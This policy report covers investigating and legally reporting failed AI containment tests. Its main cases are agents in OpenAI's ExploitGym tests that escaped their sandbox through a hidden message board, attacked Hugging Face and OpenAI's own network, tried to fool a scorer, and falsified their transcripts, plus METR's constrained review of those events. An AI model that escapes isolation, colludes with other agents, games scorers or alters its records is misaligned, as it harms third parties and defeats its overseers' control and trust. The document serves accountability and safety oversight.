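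Canada combines harsh penalties with protection for people who report. The most serious violations can bring up to ten years in prison. But if someone reports an accidental release, a missing pathogen or an incident that caused disease, prosecutors cannot use that information against them in a later criminal case unless it was false or misleading. Canadian officials and laboratory staff told GAO that people are encouraged to report despite the penalties. The experts GAO consulted made a similar argument about aviation, where reporting systems that do not punish people have produced information that improved safety.

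Most of this evidence is the opinion of people who work in these systems. None of it compares reporting before and after a change in penalties, so it cannot show how many accidents go unreported because people fear punishment. It does support a rule that protects honest reports and punishes concealment, since that gives both the guilty and the merely careless a reason to come forward. The rule would have less effect on failures that nobody has noticed. Dugway's staff, for example, believed the live spores they shipped were dead, so legal protection could not have led them to report the shipments sooner.

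## What can an outside investigator find out?

An outsider who wants to investigate a failed AI test needs an invitation from the organisation that ran it and must accept its terms, whereas the regulators of high-containment laboratories send in their own inspectors. The best evidence of what an invited outsider can achieve comes from METR's investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 sandbox escape, for which METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI was both the developer and the evaluator, so its first account was a self-review.

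### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model with its own task, and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some agents used an internal service for installing software to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

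OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility on July 21. It wrote that all the evidence pointed to models that were fixated on solving ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face for the test solutions, and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a less flattering account. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on July 19 and concerned its own network, which the agents had gone on to attack. OpenAI connected this to Hugging Face on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected its data.

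OpenAI also admitted missing earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new board. In CDC's flu accident, one team similarly had information for weeks that its leaders lacked.

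### METR's six days at OpenAI

On July 28, METR called for developers to track such incidents and have outside researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR wanted investigators to establish what had motivated a model, how training had produced that motive, and whether the developer's fixes would address it. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

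The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on much narrower terms, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains.

| What METR had asked for | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | A selection at first; by the third visit, nearly all of those for the period under study |
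| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

The team consisted of two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They made three visits of about two days each between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but used free model access worth roughly $400,000.

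The agreement set seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, since many of the exercises may be impossible to solve as intended, but it was also the most likely to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI. The agreement excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and whether its remedies were adequate.

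OpenAI also chose the period, which ran from June 26, when an agent first gained administrator rights over the internal service, to July 13, when the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. Nearly all the transcripts METR read were from July 7 or later. Those dates make sense for studying the attack on Hugging Face, but they left out the warnings in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network between July 13 and 19.

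The main model, an internal research system, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told METR that it had shut the model down and encrypted it, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it meant that METR could only read the model's stated reasoning. It could not test that reasoning by re-running the model under different conditions, as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5.

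The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5 per cent or so of the attacking agents. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis then suggested that the first might have been too harsh. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but was not confident that METR would have caught it. An open-weight model from another developer, run on OpenAI's own machines, could have provided a second opinion without confidential data going to a competitor.

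### What METR added to OpenAI's account

METR published its findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's full report. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. In July, OpenAI had referred only to "a combination of OpenAI models", which a reader could easily take to mean two. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported the new figure as a sign that the incident was much larger than people had believed. OpenAI had first described the message board at a security conference on August 5, while METR was still working on its investigation.

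METR also corrected the account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answer to any exercise. They believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by the wrong route, so they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, and the attack could not have improved their results. Hiding the answers more carefully would stop a model from stealing them, but it would do little to stop a model that already had the answers from trying to disguise how it got them. In its August post, OpenAI accepted that most agents already had the answer, but still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

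The two organisations also described the agents' scruples differently. OpenAI quoted several agents that had refused to join in or had objected to a particular tactic, and concluded that some ethical boundaries could hold even in such a group. METR found that such hesitation very rarely changed what an agent did. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack, although some may have done so only briefly. No agent warned a human, and METR's search found between three and six that had considered it. METR's figures show that OpenAI's examples, though genuine, were unusual.

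METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the scorer, not a person. If models can alter their own transcripts, an investigator needs a record they can't change, like the door logs at Cetero and CDC.

OpenAI's August report left out the exact prompt, as Forlini noted. METR did not print it either, but reported that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw.

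The two August reports agree on much, but neither independently confirms the other. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, METR and Redwood's assessment informed OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI had also read and commented on METR's drafts. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking it.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued that METR's investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the period, agreed on the questions, supplied all the data and paid for the computing. It could also remove any non-public information from the report and decline to invite METR next time. In their view, OpenAI gained the credit for an outside investigation without the scrutiny that normally comes with one.

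METR provided some of the best evidence for this criticism. In a footnote, it wrote that it depends on good working relationships with developers and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stood by its main conclusions. Auditors would recognise this as a self-interest threat, which can arise without any pressure from OpenAI.

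METR also disclosed that OpenAI had let it quote only 30 passages of the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and had removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR said that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI let METR return twice when the evidence proved inadequate. On the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested this selection by taking random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the agents behind only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI's larger version of the test suggested that the transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

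OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that METR could understand and check. This time METR found the likely author of 99 messages out of 100. If the collection had lacked the author for 5 per cent of the messages, METR would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of a result this good. The extra material changed the findings, because METR learned only on this visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying records.

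This kind of test is worth copying because it lets an outsider check a developer's selection of evidence without trusting the developer. It cannot reveal something missing from both sets of records, and here both came from OpenAI. OpenAI had also copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained extensive control of its systems. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board but couldn't rule it out. The transcripts did match Hugging Face's account of when it had cut the agents off, which gave METR one outside check.

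METR reasoned independently, reached conclusions that differed from OpenAI's, and told readers what it had been unable to examine. But the agreement limited the scope of its investigation, excluding several questions, including the most serious ones about OpenAI's own conduct. The public knows about the missed warnings in May, and about the monitoring that OpenAI had not applied to these tests, because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

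OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is hard to assess, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they should do well on that incident. An outsider could have tested the system on other cases, but METR's agreement did not cover safeguards. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings about what the agents did, but it did so as OpenAI's adviser.

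### METR's reviews of Anthropic and AISI

METR has more generous terms for investigating Anthropic's incidents than it had at OpenAI, with eight weeks, the option of an extension, and wider access. Anthropic's staff found the January break-in while assembling files for the review, before it had properly begun. This suggests that an outside review can help regardless of the reviewer's skill, because people search their own records more carefully when they expect someone else to read them.

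No findings from METR's review of Anthropic, or from its planned review of AISI, were known by early December 2026. If the eight weeks began in the autumn, a report on Anthropic could still be in preparation or redaction. The delay at AISI is harder to interpret because AISI has not published a timetable.

METR published two documents about Anthropic in November, but they concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not the break-ins. They still show how METR behaves under an agreement that allows redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic's right to redact did not prevent METR from publishing that view.

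METR's longer assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table would be valuable in an incident report. Irregular, for example, could have listed the number of affected organisations as something it knew but could not publish, so that readers knew the figure existed.

### Evaluators inside the developers

An investigation that starts after a failure has to reconstruct what happened. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders should work inside developers while models are still in training. It pointed out that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier. OpenAI's timeline supports this, since agents were already leaving messages for one another during training in May. Apollo had an interest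 in arguing for embedded evaluators, and about seven weeks after the paper it announced that it would have a place at OpenAI. But OpenAI's own employees saw the warning signs and the information still did not reach the people who needed it, so an embedded outsider would have helped only if they had recognised the problem and been free to take it to someone senior.

Anthropic's arrangement is the broader of the two that developers announced in the autumn. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face,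 which might ask better questions than most evaluators because it has been affected by another developer's failed test.

OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, each with a defined task:

| Assessor | Known terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control |
| Transluce | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of alignment |
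| METR | Works within an agreed scope |
| Goodfire | Works within an agreed scope |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out in advance what Transluce planned to assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under. This makes it easier for readers to notice if something is missing. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Its rules also provide for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

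In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. But, like NPR, he thought the pilot fell short of the access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. That criticism seems right for Apollo and Transluce, whose access is limited to particular subjects for a few weeks or months.

Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said, according to EconoTimes. METR's experience at OpenAI supports her point about repeatable tests, because outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a model that OpenAI does not let them use.

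Apollo and Transluce might not have prevented the failures at Irregular. They are studying how models behave and how OpenAI tests them, and neither has said it will check whether a contractor's machines are connected to the internet.

### When one evaluator investigates another

METR appears in almost all of these arrangements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally be barred from auditing it.

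Gyges is right that METR would struggle to meet an auditor's standard of independence, and that Anthropic can end its access. But METR can still be a useful check. OpenAI could also have ended METR's access in August, and the investigation still changed the public account of what OpenAI's agents had done and why. METR can't insist on seeing something that a developer wants to keep from it, so it is much better at explaining a failure the developer has admitted than at uncovering one the developer wants to hide.

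The planned review of AISI involves more complicated interests, because AISI helps fund METR, and METR works inside both companies whose models misbehaved. Blaming the failure mainly on AISI's open network and faulty prompts would embarrass a funder, while blaming it mainly on the models would embarrass two developers whose cooperation METR needs. These pressures may partly cancel out, but METR would have to disclose all of them for readers to judge its conclusions.

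An evaluator may also go easy on another because it could later face an investigation itself. METR had two security incidents of its own in the spring, and might hope for an understanding reviewer if it ever had a containment failure. A commercial rival investigating Irregular would have the opposite incentive, because a harsh report might win it some of Irregular's customers. Either reviewer might be fair, but readers would need to know the likely direction of any bias.

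As of early December 2026, none of these arrangements was known to cover Irregular itself. METR's review of Anthropic should include tests that ran on Irregular's machines, but transcripts can show only what a model did there, not who left the connection open, why nobody checked it, or how many other customers' tests ran on the same machines. Those answers are probably in Irregular's configuration records, network logs and correspondence with its customers. The only known investigation with access to all of these is Irregular's own "deep audit".

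## Who is legally required to report a failed AI test?

The main AI incident laws in California, New York and the EU require the company that builds a model to report incidents. Irregular's audit of its own test machines is voluntary, and these laws did not require it to tell anyone what it found. Even the developers in the Irregular cases had little that they clearly had to report, because the harm fell below California's threshold, New York's law had not taken effect, and the EU's law is not entirely clear about tests on unreleased models.

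### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and so covers the period of all the known Irregular cases. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

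- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or removes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The threshold for such a risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
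- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

The Irregular cases do not appear to meet any of these. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks under catastrophic risk, but the Irregular cases caused no known injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. No developer has reported that its model deceived it in these tests.

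The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of event, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception of the developer. Some press coverage made it sound broader. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its models broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the duty as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and a developer whose model deceived it during such a test might still have to report the deception.

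This makes the Hugging Face case harder to decide than the Irregular ones. According to Mission Local, a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later, METR published its finding that some of the agents had falsified their transcripts. Cal OES may still be right, since METR thought the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and not a person, and the deception would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk to qualify. But developers would know better how to treat the next case if Cal OES explained which part of the definition the incident did not meet.

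Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information for the legislature and governor. Until then, outsiders cannot reliably find out whether any developer has filed a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

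An evaluator or an affected party can voluntarily file a report through the public portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident to the state. That aim is sensible, since too many trivial reports would be hard to use. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion excludes most useful early warnings, including every case at Irregular.

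### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law and let New York's Department of Financial Services make rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

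The New York deadline is much shorter. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, explains that a frontier developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a developer from postponing the deadline by delaying its conclusion. As in California, the developer has 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the reports are exempt from public disclosure. If the amended Act defines an incident as California does, a repeat of the Irregular cases in 2027 would not be reportable in New York either.

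New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the Act, a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Meta, for example, could blame Irregular for a misconfiguration. That argument might help in a dispute over damages, but it should not excuse a developer from reporting, because the duty depends on what the developer knows, not on who was at fault.

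Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced models that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has a broader definition of an incident. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could not fine providers for breaking it until August 2, 2026, three days after Anthropic published its first account.

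An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so a model that copied customers' personal details could arguably cause a serious incident even if nobody lost money.

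Developers can follow the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Where the Act requires a report "without undue delay", the code sets a deadline of two days for harm to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined. A developer that has not signed has the same duty under the Act but no fixed deadline.

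The biggest doubt comes from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. But Irregular had meant its tests to be simulations, so a developer could argue that it had nothing to report when an unreleased model reached a real company by accident. This argument applies most clearly to Anthropic's internal research model.

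However, the code expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. It would also be odd if an exclusion meant to leave private research alone covered an attack on a stranger's website. The wording favours applying the exclusion, even though doing so fits poorly with its purpose. Developers would find it much harder to rely on the exclusion if the model was already on sale in the EU when Irregular tested it.

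| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| Who must report | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Report public? | No | No | No duty to publish |
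| Binds an outside evaluator? | No | No | No |
| Duty to tell the affected party? | No | No | No |

Suppose that all three laws had been in force and had covered the Irregular cases. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by July 24, and OpenAI learned of its case on July 29. Their deadlines would have been:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | July 27 | August 1 |
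| EU code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | July 29 | August 3 |
| California, 15 days | August 8 | August 13 |
| Actual publication | July 30 | August 4 |

Both companies could probably have met even New York's deadline, since a first report to the authorities can be much shorter than a public account. If Irregular told Google in late July, California's deadline would have passed about a month before Google's confirmation in mid-September. But Google could have reported privately on time without saying anything in public.

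### How the laws could reach an evaluator

Irregular, METR and AISI test models that other organisations have trained, so none of them appears to be a frontier developer or a provider. SB 53 also bars developers, but not evaluators, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Irregular's August report could not have broken that rule, whatever it left out.

The laws affect evaluators only indirectly, through developers. SB 53 requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that does not follow its framework. A developer that had promised in its framework to keep tests isolated would therefore have a reason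 to require the same of the evaluator by contract. But only the developer could enforce that contract, and it might prefer to settle a breach quietly.

SB 53's deadline also starts when the developer discovers an incident. The law does not require an evaluator to tell the developer promptly, so a contract would have to require it, as the UK medicines regulator recommends for clinical trials.

Employees of an evaluator may also lack the law's whistleblower protection. SB 53 bars a developer from silencing or punishing an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition does not specify whose employee this must be, but the surrounding rules cover notices in the developer's workplaces and a reporting channel inside the company, which suggests that it means the developer's own employees. If so, an engineer at Irregular who wanted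 to report the open connection would have to rely on general employment law.

### Breach notification falls on the victim

Data protection law covers ordinary break-ins, but it places the main duty on the organisation that lost the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has largely kept, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. A controller must notify its regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must tell them too. A processor must tell its controller of a breach without undue delay.

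When a model breaks into a company's customer database, that company is normally the controller. Irregular was not a processor for the affected companies, because they had never asked it to handle data for them, so it had no processor's duty to warn them. If one of the companies Anthropic contacted on July 27 was in the EU, held customers' details in its database, and first learned of the break-in from Anthropic's message, it would have had until about July 30 to notify its regulator. It would only then have started its own investigation, after Anthropic had already spent several days on one.

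This rule makes sense for an ordinary burglary, where no one expects the burglar to report the theft, but it works badly when the intruder belongs to an identifiable company that has logs of the whole attack. If those logs contain copied personal data, the developer and the evaluator may have duties of their own, because they could become controllers of the copy. As controllers, they would have to protect the data and have a lawful reason for keeping it, but they would not clearly be responsible for reporting the original breach.

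KQED noted that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule requires AI developers to disclose containment failures.

### When a report is also an admission

Computer misuse laws punish unauthorised access but do not require anyone to report it. An incident report may therefore give prosecutors or the victim evidence they would not otherwise have.

Prosecutors would have difficulty with the Irregular cases because the main offences depend on what a person intended or knew. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised. Irregular's staff meant the models to attack invented companies and believed the network was sealed. Opus 4.7's reasoning correctly identified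 its target as real, but a model's reasoning does not fit easily into either law because a court cannot convict a model. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been a crime under the US Act if a foreign state had done it, but that comparison assumes the state acted intentionally.

Ignorance becomes a weaker defence with each published incident. An evaluator that discovered an open connection and kept running tests on it could no longer use that defence. Even if the evaluator committed no crime, an affected party could sue it for negligence, which does not require intent.

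Under US federal rules of evidence, an opponent can generally use a company's own statements against it, but cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. A cautious lawyer might therefore approve a long list of fixes and cut the explanation of what went wrong, although affected parties and other evaluators need both.

Reports made under SB 53 are confidential from the public, but Cal OES can pass them to other state agencies. Canada promises people who report laboratory accidents that it will not use their reports against them, but SB 53 contains no such promise to developers.

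### What governments did after the incidents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to act. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on November 15. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state was also treating the company as a public nuisance, a long-established legal term for something that interferes with the rights of the whole community.

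Because of the word "knowingly", a report can become an admission. OpenAI had disclosed in August that one of its teams saw warning signs in May, which would help anyone trying to prove that the company knew of the danger. Staying silent would not necessarily have been safer for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and a subpoena might have uncovered the same facts. But lawyers advising other developers and evaluators will have noticed the risk in reporting.

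The subpoena and the lawsuit targeted OpenAI, not Irregular. Bonta said in September that the state was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026).

The federal government's response is harder to judge because it has not published its testing framework. President Trump ordered the framework on June 2, before the summer's disclosures, so the incidents did not prompt it. The White House finished it by the deadline at the start of August and discussed it with companies on August 4. Participation is voluntary, and the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to set confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk rules for that period and cover the "trusted partners" that would also get early access.

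Mills learned from people briefed on the framework that it limits which government employees can use the models, requires high-security storage and calls for detailed logs of who has access. These measures protect a model from the people around it but would not necessarily protect outsiders from the model, and that second kind of protection failed at Irregular. Neither account mentions a duty on testers to report a containment failure, but the unpublished text could contain one. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". The secrecy is particularly awkward here because the government is itself an evaluator when it tests a model, and the public does not know whether the government would have to disclose a failure of its own.

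OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an obvious interest in making the claim. The earlier bill would also have required yearly outside audits.

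In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state published its recommendations on November 18. They include broader incident reporting and mandatory independent testing, but they are not yet law.

Newsom has already signed two bills that come closer to regulating evaluators directly. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. AB 1405 concerns auditors who check compliance with state law, so it might not cover a company such as Irregular, which tests what a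 model can do. The announcement does not mention any duty on these organisations to report failures in their own test environments.

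## How could the duties be divided?

An evaluator could give up some control over how its failures become known and still do most of the testing. A dangerous-capability test involves at least seven duties, and only a few combinations of them let one organisation both cause a failure and hide it. The list of duties and the three designs that follow are this report's own synthesis, drawing on published proposals, US transport accident investigations, and the public reports that companies write after mistakes in issuing website security certificates.

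### Seven duties in one test

| Duty | Who held it in the Irregular case |
|---|---|
| Building the test environment | Irregular; Anthropic wrote the prompt for its own tests |
| Certifying that the environment is sealed | Nobody |
| Watching network traffic and keeping the logs | Irregular and its customers each kept records; nobody is known to have watched the connections live |
| Classifying and counting incidents | Each developer for its own cases; only Irregular could count them all, and it published no total |
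| Notifying affected parties | Anthropic for its first three cases; unclear for most of the others |
| Publishing the account | Irregular and each developer separately |
| Approving a restart | Irregular and each developer, for themselves |

The most damaging gap was that nobody had the job of certifying that the network was sealed. Anthropic and Irregular had divided the work, and either could have checked the connection. Bringing in more organisations could make this worse, because each may assume that another has done the check. Every duty therefore needs one named holder who signs for it. A certificate might record that an engineer tried and failed to reach the internet from 40 listed machines on a given morning. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, cites evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves the results.

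Decisions to resume testing were just as informal. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to WDEZ, and decided for itself when to resume. Irregular paused the tests involved in OpenAI's case and told OpenAI it had added safeguards. OpenAI then relayed this to the public. No outsider is known to have confirmed that the network was sealed before testing resumed.

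An evaluator can safely both build a network and monitor its traffic, as long as someone else has a copy of the logs. Whoever builds the network should not also certify it, because someone who forgot a setting is likely to forget to check it. An organisation that holds the only logs should not be the only one to count the incidents in them, because nobody else could correct the count. Whoever first learns of a break-in should be responsible for warning the affected parties, because stolen passwords remain usable while companies discuss who should do it.

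The AI Evaluator Forum already has a standard for evaluators, AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, has published an account of how it applies AEF-1. It never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it does not let developers redact unfavourable findings. If it redacts something itself, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It also promises to correct errors in its reports, but its published practices do not cover failures in its own test environment. The forum could address such failures by adding one sentence to the standard, barring evaluators and their customers from withholding the number of organisations a model has attacked.

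### Copied logs and a fixed report

The cheapest design leaves all seven duties with the evaluator, but no longer lets it hold the only copy of its network logs or decide what an incident report covers or when it is published.

A recorder at the edge of the test network would log the time, machine and amount of data for every connection to an outside address. It would immediately send a copy to an outside organization, such as a university or an accounting firm, which would not alter or delete records at the evaluator's request. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement, called escrow, for evaluators' notes and other sensitive material. That arrangement is mainly meant to protect developers' secrets, but the paper also warns that an assessment may lose credibility if the developer has too much control over the evaluator's records. For the same reason, neither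 the evaluator nor its customer should hold the copy.

Connection records reveal little about an unreleased model, because they contain neither its reasoning nor its answers. They show when a developer is testing, which might interest a rival, so the evaluator could replace customers' names with codes. A more cautious evaluator could send only a daily hash, a short string calculated from the log. Changing the log would change the hash, so the holder could detect tampering. But the holder could not use the hash to recover a log that the evaluator had deleted, so full copies are better evidence.

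The holder could also run an alarm. Since any outside connection from a sealed network is a fault, a simple program could alert the evaluator and its customer within seconds. The alarm would add no time to a test that has to finish in 48 to 72 hours, but it would work only if the recorder captured all the traffic. If the same engineers set up the recorder and the barrier, one mistake could disable both, so someone else should install the recorder.

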